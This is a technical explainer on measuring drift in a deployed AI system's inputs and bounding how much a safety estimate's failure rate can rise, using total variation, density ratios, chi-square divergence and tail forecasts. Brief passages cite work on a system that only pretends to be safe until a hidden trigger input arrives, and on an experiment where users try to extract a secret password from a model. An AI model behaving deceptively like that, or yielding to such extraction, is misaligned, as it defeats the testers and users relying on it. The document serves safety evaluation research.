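# Monitoring drift in the inputs of deployed AI systems and deciding when to re-estimate risk

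## What a safety estimate covers and how total variation measures change in inputs

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually run it on a set of test inputs, count the harmful outputs and report a failure rate. After release, the inputs change as new users arrive, existing users find new tasks, and world events alter what people ask about. Drift monitoring compares the inputs a deployed system receives with the test inputs, so that the operator can judge whether the estimated failure rate is still valid or needs to be re-estimated.

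The reference distribution, P, is the probability distribution of inputs on which the developers made the safety estimate. The current distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs the system receives now. Drift is any difference between P and Q that arises after the estimate. Risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input leads to a harmful outcome, written R_P for inputs drawn from P and R_Q for inputs drawn from Q. The conditional risk, which varies across inputs, is the probability of harm given a particular input or category of inputs. R_P is the average of the conditional risks, weighted by how often each input occurs under P.

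### What a measured failure rate covers

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers sampled their prompts. A change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For instance, a stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures produces a higher rate.

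Drift concerns how inputs are sampled. Kaur shows that finding zero failures on one input distribution puts no upper bound on risk under another, unless some assumption links the two. Suppose a system fails on every input in some region and nowhere else. If that region has almost no probability under P but almost all the probability under Q, a test on P will very likely find no failures, yet nearly every request under Q will end in harm. A limit on the distance between P and Q can supply the link, provided the conditional risks have stayed the same.

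Test inputs can also differ from real inputs on the day of release. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of adversarial prompts, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so real attack traffic may be closer to the benchmarks. Because such a mismatch already exists when testers make the estimate, it is not drift, and a monitor that compares later traffic with release-day traffic will not detect it.

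### From failures in a sample to an upper confidence bound

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs independently from P and observes no failures. The true risk may still be above zero. If it were u, the chance of observing no failures would be (1 − u)^3000, which is just under 5% at u = 0.001 and smaller for any larger u. The developer can therefore report, at 95% confidence, that the risk under P is at most about 0.001. This figure is the upper confidence bound, U, which the true risk under P exceeds only with a small, stated probability.

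When none of N inputs fail, the exact formula is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and gives 2,995 as the smallest sample that brings U below 0.001. When some inputs do fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe as the largest error rate consistent with the observed number of errors. It is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 inputs raises U to about 0.0016, and three failures raise it to about 0.0026.

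The 5% is the maximum chance that the audit procedure produces a U below the true risk. If many developers each ran an independent audit of a size fixed in advance, at least 95% of them would obtain a U at or above the true risk. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of having a risk below 0.001, or that users will see no failures. At a risk of 0.001, a service with a million requests a day would produce about a thousand harmful outcomes daily. A tester who keeps sampling until the result looks good loses the guarantee and needs a sequential method instead.

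Independence is the assumption that testers most often break. They tend to write prompts in families, with many paraphrases of one template, and the answers within a family resemble each other. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ the correlation within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles, to 0.0019. (That is a rough figure. A proper interval models the correlation directly.)

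A safety estimate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behavior on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. These figures give a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

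### Three kinds of change after release

An input shift is a change in how often different inputs arrive, while the conditional risk of each input stays the same. When the school year starts, for example, a chat assistant may receive many more homework questions, each no more dangerous than before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies a version of it called "natural prompt distribution shift". Its baseline is the data used to fine-tune the model, whereas a safety monitor would use the data behind the safety estimate.

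A conditional shift is a change in the conditional risk of the same inputs. Suppose users ask the assistant for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and it gives the same figure as always even though a regulator has since lowered the recommended maximum. That answer can now injure someone. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists concept shift and concept drift as other names for this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define "concept drift" more narrowly in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, reserving it for cases in which the distribution of inputs stays the same, though they concede that in practice the distribution and the conditional risk often change together.

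The operator can also change the system itself. If the operator connects the assistant to an e-mail account, the assistant may respond to a request to write to one's landlord by sending a message, where it used to produce a draft. This also changes conditional risk, but the cause is a decision that somebody made on a known date and could have logged. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists such changes: new or compressed weights, and revisions to system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access and the rules that route requests to different models.

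A business that builds on another company's model may not have access to the log. Customers call DeepSeek's model by the name deepseek-chat, which stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the system it serves is the one in its published evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same result for the public documentation of 13 developers and hosting companies.

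Continual learning, in which a model's weights update as people use it, would remove the known date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users who push back on its refusals. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and the results of its original refusal test no longer apply. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after even an ordinary update, so harder testing beforehand would not solve the problem.

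An input monitor can detect only input shift. If the painkiller question arrives as often as before, the monitor's data look the same whether or not the answer has become dangerous. Dolin and colleagues similarly note that a statistical test for covariate shift needs only inputs, while a test for concept drift also needs labels (judgments of the correct or actual outcome), which are slow and expensive to obtain. They add that an input-only test relies on the assumption that conditional risks have not changed, which usually cannot be verified without a separate test. Other changes may leave indirect traces in the inputs, as when users rephrase requests because an updated model refuses more of them, but an operator cannot rely on this.

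Whether a change counts as an input shift or a conditional shift also depends on how finely the inputs are described. Suppose questions about drug interactions replace questions about sleep. No single question has become riskier, so this is an input shift. But if a monitor records only the category "health questions", the same change appears as a rise in that category's conditional risk, with no change in the inputs.

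### Total variation distance

To measure input shift one needs a distance between P and Q. Consider an invented assistant whose operator sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Share at evaluation (P) | Share later (Q) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Programming | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Health questions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

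Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. An event is any set of inputs, such as all requests about programming or health. With four categories, there are sixteen possible events. The probability changes most for requests about computer security, rising from 0.05 to 0.15, so TV is 0.10.

Total variation can also be computed without searching through events, as half the sum of the absolute differences in shares: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. Here that is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. The sum is halved because both sets of shares add up to 1, so the categories that grew gained exactly what the others lost, and the sum counts that amount twice. The event with the largest gap consists of all the categories that grew, because leaving one of them out or adding one that shrank would narrow the gap.

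TV is also the smallest share of probability mass that must be moved to turn P into Q. In the example, this means relabeling 10 of every 100 requests from writing help to computer security. Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, prove the general version using the overlap, which is the sum over categories of the smaller of the two shares. In the example, the overlap is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90, which equals 1 − TV. One can draw a request from P and a request from Q so that they fall in the same category with probability 0.90, and no method of pairing them gives a higher probability. Their example is a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The TV is 0.1, and one can pair the flips so that the coins disagree only 10% of the time.

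TV runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no inputs. It measures absolute changes in share, so a small category can grow many times over without changing TV much. In the example, security requests tripled and TV was 0.10. A category that grew a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, would contribute less than 0.01. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) computes TV on inputs and outcomes jointly. This joint TV bounds how much expected loss, and therefore risk, can change. It is never smaller than TV on inputs alone, and the two are equal when conditional risks are unchanged.

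### Adding up steps and grouping inputs

TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to Q is at most the distance from P to any intermediate distribution plus the distance from that distribution to Q. Suppose the shift in the table took five months, with 0.02 of the traffic moving from writing help to security each month. A monitor that compares each month only with the one before will record 0.02 five times and perhaps never raise an alarm, although the total has reached 0.10. Summing the monthly distances gives an upper limit on the total shift, but the limit is loose if traffic swings back and forth with the seasons. Comparing each month directly with P avoids both problems.

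Processing the data can only lower TV or leave it unchanged. Any event defined on the processed inputs corresponds to an event on the original inputs, so processing creates no new differences between the distributions and may hide existing ones. This is the data-processing inequality. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) studies how much closer two distributions become after passing through a noisy channel. For a monitor, processing includes sorting requests by topic, cutting them to a maximum length, and converting them into numerical vectors (embeddings).

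Grouping can hide a shift completely. If the operator in the example had put writing help and computer security into one category, its share would have been 0.55 both before and after, and the measured TV would have been zero. The true TV between categories is therefore a lower limit on the TV between the full texts of the requests. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the full-text TV is hard to estimate directly. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses categories and acknowledges the loss of detail. It fixes the categories in advance, counts evaluation tasks and deployment tasks in each, and treats half the sum of the differences as a distance "at a declared resolution".

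Finer categories reveal more of the changes in inputs, but each contains fewer test results. If the 3,000 clean test inputs from earlier followed the shares in the table, only 150 of them concerned computer security. Zero failures in 150 gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.02 for that category alone, twenty times the bound for the whole system. Guaranteeing many categories at once requires even more examples in each. Priye and colleagues calculate that, with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of certification, while fifty groups need 450 each.

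Other common drift measures include Kullback–Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance and kernel distance (maximum mean discrepancy). Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it depends on which distribution comes first and can become infinite when a category absent from P appears in Q, whereas TV is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Wasserstein distance multiplies the mass moved by how far it moves, so a tiny share moved very far can dominate the result, as *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) shows with an example. Kernel distance depends on a chosen measure of similarity between inputs, while TV does not require measuring how near two inputs are.

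## How far a given drift can move a risk estimate

If conditional risks stay fixed, the total variation distance between P and Q limits how far the risk can rise. Operators can use this limit as a simple test of whether an old safety estimate is still valid. The test is often much stricter than necessary, and for very rare harms almost any change in traffic fails it. Operators who know more about the drift, such as which inputs became more common, can get tighter limits.

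### The basic bound and what it assumes

Treat each request together with its outcome as one random draw, and let A be the event that the outcome is harmful. R_P is then the probability of A under P, and R_Q is its probability under Q. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and A is one such event. Therefore

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

Exchanging P and Q gives R_Q ≥ R_P − TV, so drift of the same size could also have made the system safer.

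R_P and TV alone cannot give a lower ceiling. For example, a system might receive two kinds of request, one that always ends in harm and one that never does. If the harmful kind makes up a share p of requests under P and p + d under Q, then TV is d and the risk rises from p to p + d, which equals the ceiling.

The four-category assistant from the previous section shows when the bound holds. Suppose the harm rate is 0.0005 for writing help, 0.001 for programming, 0.002 for health questions and 0.02 for computer security, and that the operator knows these rates exactly. If the harm rate for security requests then doubles to 0.04 while the shares of traffic stay the same, TV measured on inputs alone is zero, but the risk rises by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. TV measured on inputs and outcomes jointly is 0.001, which equals the rise in risk. The bound therefore holds when TV covers inputs and outcomes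 jointly, or when it covers inputs alone and the conditional risks have not changed.

Some drift changes both the inputs and the risk conditional on them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose subjects adapt to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who temporarily inflate their reported income. Reported income then predicts repayment less well, so the conditional risk changes along with the inputs. The paper defines the distribution after adaptation jointly over features and true labels, so the total variation (TV) distance between two such distributions covers both changes.

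Measuring the joint distance requires labelled outcomes from current traffic, and an operator with enough of those could estimate R_Q directly. So in practice, relying on the bound means assuming that conditional risks have stayed fixed.

The bound also extends to harms of different severity. If every outcome has a loss between 0 and a maximum L, the expected loss changes by at most L × TV.

### When the old estimate still guarantees the limit

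The developer does not know R_P, only the upper confidence bound U. With 95% confidence R_P is at most U, and in that case R_Q is at most U + TV. The old estimate therefore still guarantees the risk limit, τ, whenever

U + TV ≤ τ.

The guarantee holds as long as the drift does not exceed the margin, τ − U. If 3,000 clean test inputs gave U = 0.001 and the limit τ is 0.006, the margin is 0.005, so the guarantee holds if no more than 0.5% of the traffic has moved.

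Applying the condition requires knowing the true TV or an upper limit on it. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* proves the same inequality for false alarms and warns that a small sample of deployment data does not supply such a limit for unrestricted text, for reasons the next section explains. If the operator's upper limit on TV has a 5% chance of being too low, the two chances of error add up to 10%, and the combined guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

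Robotics has a close parallel, because engineers test a robot in a simulator and then run it in the real world. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, compute the same upper confidence bound from simulated runs and add an allowance, α, for how much the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied. Whenever the failure probability rose by no more than α, the enlarged bound held at least as often as its confidence level required.

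Their formulas also give the confidence lost by leaving the allowance out. For the same audit of 3,000 inputs, suppose drift has added 0.0005 to the risk. If R_P was just under 0.0005, the current risk is just under 0.001 and the reported U still covers it. If R_P was slightly above 0.0005, a clean audit gives a U that is too low, and the chance of a clean audit at that R_P is about 22%. An operator who keeps reporting the old U at 95% confidence may therefore have only about 78% confidence.

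### Which traffic moved matters as much as how much

In the running example, the risk under P is 0.50 × 0.0005 + 0.30 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00185. After 10% of the traffic moves from writing help to computer security, the same sum with the new shares gives 0.0038. The risk has roughly doubled but is still well below the limit of 0.006. The basic bound is 0.00185 + 0.10, or about 0.102, about seventeen times the limit. An operator who used this bound would have to re-estimate the risk even though the system still meets the limit.

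The bound is loose because it assumes that every request that arrived is certain to cause harm and every request that left was harmless. One can do better by looking at the conditional risks. The categories that grew gained a total share equal to TV, and the categories that shrank lost the same total. If conditional risks are fixed, the change in risk is exactly

R_Q − R_P = TV × (average conditional risk of the traffic gained − average conditional risk of the traffic lost).

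Neither average can fall outside the range of the conditional risks, from r_min to r_max. This gives the sharper bound:

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV × (r_max − r_min).

In the example, the bound is 0.00185 + 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.0005) = 0.0038, which equals the actual risk because the traffic moved from the safest category to the most dangerous one. If the same 10% moved from writing help to programming instead, TV would again be 0.10, but the risk would rise only to 0.0019, an increase one thirty-ninth as large. A monitor that reports only TV cannot distinguish these two shifts.

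The sharper bound follows from an inequality in *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016). Under that inequality, the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most twice the quantity's largest absolute value times TV. Subtracting a constant from the quantity doesn't affect the change in its average. Subtracting the midpoint of its range makes the largest absolute value half the range, so the bound becomes the range times TV. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a similar refinement when certifying control actions. It multiplies the drift by a cap that depends on the candidate action and never exceeds 1, so the same drift reduces the certificate less for actions with lower caps.

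But an operator needs evidence for r_max, and there is usually least evidence about the most dangerous category. An audit of 3,000 inputs from the running example would include about 150 security requests and five or six failures across all categories. With six failures, U is about 0.0039. If separate tests have established that no category's harm rate exceeds 0.02, the drift can add at most 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 (taking r_min as zero, which requires no evidence). The total is 0.0059, just under the limit. Without such tests, the operator has to set r_max to 1, which gives the basic bound again.

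Each category's harm rate must also stay the same, and a change in the mix of requests within a category can alter it.

### Rare catastrophes

For a catastrophic harm, the limit might be one in a million. Even if U were zero, the margin would be only 0.000001, and the validity condition would fail once more than one request in a million had changed, because the new requests might always lead to the catastrophe. A service with a million requests a day would reach that level with one new request a day. The shift in the running example is 100,000 times that size.

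The sharper bound does not help much here, because a single input that reliably triggers the catastrophe puts r_max close to 1, and testers can seldom rule out such an input. A rise from 0.400000 to 0.400001 in one category adds as much to TV as a rise from zero to 0.000001 in another, but the second matters far more for rare harms.

### Bounds that scale with the old risk

Ratios capture this difference. Suppose no input is more than B times as frequent under Q as it was under P. Risk is a sum over inputs of frequency times conditional risk, and each term grows by a factor of at most B, so

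R_Q ≤ B × R_P.

In the running example, computer security has the largest ratio, 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, so the bound is 3 × 0.00185 = 0.00555, below the limit of 0.006. The same shift, which moved 10% of the traffic, can raise a catastrophe risk of one in ten million to at most three in ten million, still below the catastrophe limit of one in a million.

When conditional risks vary across inputs, a developer can compute the exact worst case under such a cap. With B = 3, the worst possible Q draws all its traffic from the most dangerous third of P. In the running example, that third consists of all security and health requests and some programming requests, and its average risk is 0.0043. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes this equivalence between capping the density ratio and averaging the loss over the worst fraction of the data. *Evaluating Model Performance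 Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops an estimator for such worst cases, with an upper confidence bound, that developers can apply before release. A developer could publish the risk for the worst third of test inputs, and an operator would later need to check only that no category's share of traffic had more than tripled.

The cap is a strong assumption because an input that P never produced makes the ratio infinite. Almost every long prompt is new, word for word, so in practice an operator has to compare categories and assume that the harm rate within each stays fixed. The ratio also doesn't detect changes in conditional risk. Priye and colleagues point out that when the input distribution stays the same, density ratios contain no information for correcting the estimate. The ratios can be modest for an ordinary shift. In CLINC, a collection of queries to a virtual assistant,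 Priye and colleagues found that queries outside the assistant's supported tasks made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. If queries are divided only into supported and unsupported, the TV between the two mixtures is 0.12 and the largest ratio is 2.9.

Developers can try to make P broader so that fewer inputs are new. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes ways to estimate the probability of catastrophe on a fixed input distribution, but acknowledges that drift might make such estimates "highly uninformative" about real use. It suggests adding noise to the training inputs or having other AI systems generate realistic dangerous ones. Spreading probability over more inputs makes the ratio finite but may leave it enormous, because the inputs that matter get only a tiny share of the probability. The center also describes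 a case that broadening P would not fix, in which a system only pretends to be safe and waits for one particular input that the testers do not know about and cannot produce.

The chi-square divergence is less demanding, as it averages the squared ratios instead of limiting the largest. It is defined as χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x), and the bound is

R_Q ≤ R_P + √(V × χ²),

where V is the variance under P of the harm indicator, which equals 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise. This variance is R_P(1 − R_P), or nearly R_P when harm is rare. The proof writes the change in risk as an average under P of two factors, (Q/P − 1) and (harm indicator − R_P), and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product. Katsoulakis and colleagues list the result as the Chapman–Robbins bound. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives a formula for χ² that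 implies no smaller factor would work for every possible quantity.

In the running example, χ² is 0.01/0.50 + 0.01/0.05 = 0.22, and the bound on the current risk is 0.022. If the operator knows the category harm rates, they can use the variance of those rates across requests as V. This variance is much smaller, and it lowers the bound to 0.00382, almost the true value. But for the catastrophe with an old risk of one in ten million, the chi-square bound is about 0.00015, which is 150 times the limit of one in a million. The bound depends on the square root of the old risk, which is much larger than the risk itself when the risk is very small. The old risk would have to be below about five in a trillion for the bound to stay under the limit.

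| Bound | What the operator must know about the drift | Running example (actual risk 0.0038) | Catastrophe with old risk 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_P + TV | TV | 0.102 | 0.10 |
| R_P + TV × range | TV and the range of conditional risk | 0.0038 | 0.10 if some input always causes it |
| B × R_P | Largest density ratio | 0.00555 | 0.0000003 |
| R_P + √(V × χ²) | Chi-square divergence | 0.022 | 0.00015 |

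Some measures fall between the average squared ratio and the largest ratio. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that if the Rényi divergence of order k, which averages the k-th power of the ratio, is bounded, then the new probability of any event is at most a constant times the old probability raised to the power 1 − 1/k. With k = 2 this is a square root, as in the chi-square bound. With k = 10 the exponent is 0.9, and the bound for the catastrophe in the table is about 0.0000011, only just over the limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many monitors report, is the limiting case as k approaches 1 and the exponent approaches zero. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses Rényi divergence because it finds that the usual bound based on Kullback–Leibler divergence is not useful for rare events.

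All of these bounds start from a measured R_P or U. When testers observe no failures in N test inputs, U is about 3/N, so even a million inputs only bring it down to about three in a million. A developer who needs to support a lower figure must get more information from each test input.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a query can have a small but measurable chance of eliciting a harmful response even if none of the sampled responses was harmful. They call this chance the elicitation probability, and it is the conditional risk of that query. One can often compute the probability of a specific harmful output from a language model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

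The method estimates how dangerous the worst queries will be when a system receives more queries than were tested. It converts each test query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that one query in n will exceed, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

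Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.0001. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives −6.1 and −4.1, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.002 and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 0.017.

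Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. These are good results for deployments so much larger than the evaluation sets, but the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch but cannot account for changes over time.

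Drift can make such a forecast badly wrong while barely changing common drift measures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions are, the gap between their tails can be arbitrarily large once the deployment is large enough. For example, suppose the risk scores under P follow an exponential distribution, so that a share e^(−s) of inputs scores above s, and one input in a million scores above 13.8. Suppose Q is the same as P, except that one input in a million, chosen at random, is replaced with an input drawn from those that score above 1,000 under P. The Wasserstein distance is the share moved times the average distance moved, 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also at most 0.001, because the replacements have a divergence of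 1,000 from P and make up only a millionth of Q. Yet the score that one input in a million exceeds rises from 13.8 to at least 1,000. Replacing fewer inputs with more extreme ones can make both measures smaller and the gap larger.

The forecast can also fail without drift. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by how likely the model was to open its response with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the highest score in deployment exceeded the forecast for all eleven. In one case, with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts split at random from the same set, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They attribute such errors partly to the curvature of the tail, which a straight line misses, and partly to rare kinds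 of input that the evaluation set lacks by chance. Jones and colleagues used queries from an AI model that received the same type of instruction each time. Those queries were probably more uniform than real prompts, which may be why the forecasts did better there.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a deliberate shift, in an experiment where users try to extract a password that the model is instructed to keep secret. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

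The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error about sixtyfold, both with and without the shift. Under the shift, though, the training used samples from the deployment distribution, which an operator would not have in advance if nobody anticipated the drift.

### The same bound for prediction sets

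Statisticians have worked out a closely related result for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers rather than one. The set should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, say 90%, called its coverage. The size of the set is based on the model's errors on earlier, labelled examples (the calibration data). The coverage guarantee requires that the calibration examples and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates this condition.

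Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of total variation (TV) distances, one for each earlier example. Each is the distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after that example is swapped with the new one. If the examples are independent and the TV distance between an earlier example's distribution and the new one's is d, that example's term is at most 2d − d². With a 90% coverage target and d = 0.10 for every earlier example, coverage could therefore fall by up to 19 percentage points, to 71%.

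When all the calibration data predate the drift, a direct argument avoids most of the factor of two. For any fixed calibration data, drift raises the probability that the set misses the true answer by at most TV, just as it does the probability of harm in the basic bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* uses this argument, which gives coverage of at least 80% in the example. That figure is an average over possible calibration samples, so an operator with an unlucky sample may have had coverage below 90% even before the drift.

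The weights let the method rely more on recent data. Suppose the distribution drifts steadily, with each step back in time adding 0.001 to the TV from the new example. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, coverage could fall by as much as 67 percentage points under Barber and colleagues' bound, from 90% to 23%. If each example instead gets 5% less weight than the one after it, the possible loss falls to 3.7 points. But the 1,000 examples then have a combined weight of only 19, and the resulting sets are usually larger. An operator who pools old and new safety tests faces the same trade-off. In an experiment on Australian electricity data, the standard method's coverage dropped far below 90% over a long stretch, while the weighted method's stayed close to the target.

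Barber and colleagues derive their bound from a stronger one that compares only the model's errors, not the full inputs and outcomes. If the drift affects features that the model does not use, its errors may keep the same distribution even though the TV between inputs is close to 1. Similarly, R_Q depends only on how often each level of conditional risk occurs, so a large change in topics among equally safe requests does not alter it. Operators seldom know the conditional risks well enough to compare them directly, but a score that closely tracks them would be better to monitor than the text of the requests.

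Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, tighten the result further by replacing TV with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is based only on the probability that an error falls within an interval and is never larger than TV. But they call the practical value of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable, because a correction is useful only when the distributions are already close. Barber and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee is meaningless if the TV terms are large, and that choosing the weights requires some prior knowledge of how the data drift.

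## What samples can and cannot show about total variation

An old safety estimate still guarantees the risk limit if the drift is smaller than the margin, but an operator cannot observe the drift directly. The operator has only samples, usually stored evaluation inputs drawn from P and a log of recent requests drawn from Q. Samples are often enough to prove that P and Q are far apart. Proving that they are close takes a great many inputs when the inputs fall into categories, and is impossible for continuous data unless the operator assumes something about how P and Q can differ.

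### Why the simplest estimate is too high

The plug-in estimate replaces the true shares in the TV formula with the observed ones, and it is too high on average. Even if P and Q are identical, two samples rarely contain the same number of requests in every category. Because the formula uses absolute values, these accidental surpluses and shortfalls add up instead of canceling.

Suppose both samples contain n inputs from the same uniform distribution over K categories. For each category, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard deviation of about √(2/(Kn)). The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so each category contributes about 2/√(πKn) to the sum. Adding K such terms and halving gives an apparent TV of √(K/(πn)). With 100 categories and 1,000 inputs per sample, the apparent TV is 0.18 even though there is no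 drift.

The four-category assistant from the earlier sections has less noise. With 1,000 inputs per sample and no drift, its apparent TV averages about 0.027. The margin in the earlier example was 0.005, so the noise alone is more than five times the drift the operator can tolerate. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so bringing it down to 0.005 takes about 30,000 inputs per sample.

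An operator can measure this noise by splitting the reference sample at random into two halves and computing the TV between them. Any difference between the halves is due to chance. Because the halves are smaller than the full sample, this somewhat overstates the full sample's noise. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, subtract the distances between such halves when calculating a lower bound on drift.

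The bias also makes an upper bound easy to construct. Since the estimate is already too high on average, one only has to add an allowance for samples that happen to look unusually similar. Changing one input in a sample of n moves the estimate by at most 1/n. From this, McDiarmid's inequality gives an allowance of

√( ½ ln(1/α) × (1/n + 1/m) ),

where n and m are the two sample sizes and α is the accepted chance of error. Hore and Barber use this argument for a modified version of TV, and it works equally well for ordinary TV between categories. With 1,000 inputs per sample and α = 5%, the allowance is 0.055. If there were no drift, the operator of the four-category assistant would typically report that TV is at most about 0.08. Getting that figure down to 0.005 would take about 270,000 inputs in each sample.

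If only the 3,000 audit inputs represent P, the allowance is at least 0.022, no matter how much current traffic the operator collects. Developers can lower this minimum by storing many more inputs from P than they label, because comparing inputs does not require labels.

Both samples must consist of independent inputs, but the inputs within a sample need not all come from the same distribution. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a single sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the TV between the observed shares of K categories and the average of the true shares is at most (√K + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / (2√n). A week of traffic can therefore support a statement about the week's average even if the mix changes from day to day. With 100 categories, 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.20.

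### How many inputs the best methods need

When there are more categories than inputs, the plug-in estimate is of little use because most categories are missing from at least one of the samples. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, show that with K categories and n inputs its worst-case error is on the order of √(K/n), so n has to be much larger than K for the estimate to be accurate. They also construct an estimator that is about as accurate with n inputs as the plug-in estimate is with n ln n. It becomes accurate once n is much larger than K/ln K, and they prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor below what this estimator achieves.

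The plug-in estimate does worst on categories whose shares are nearly equal under P and Q. The function |p − q| has a kink at p = q, so noise in either direction counts as drift. The better estimator uses the observed shares to find categories near the kink and replaces the absolute value there with a close polynomial approximation. One can estimate a polynomial in the true shares without bias, so the only bias left is the small approximation error. For other categories, the method uses the ordinary difference. This reduces the number of inputs needed only modestly. With a million categories, ln K is about 14, so the operator still needs many tens of thousands of inputs.

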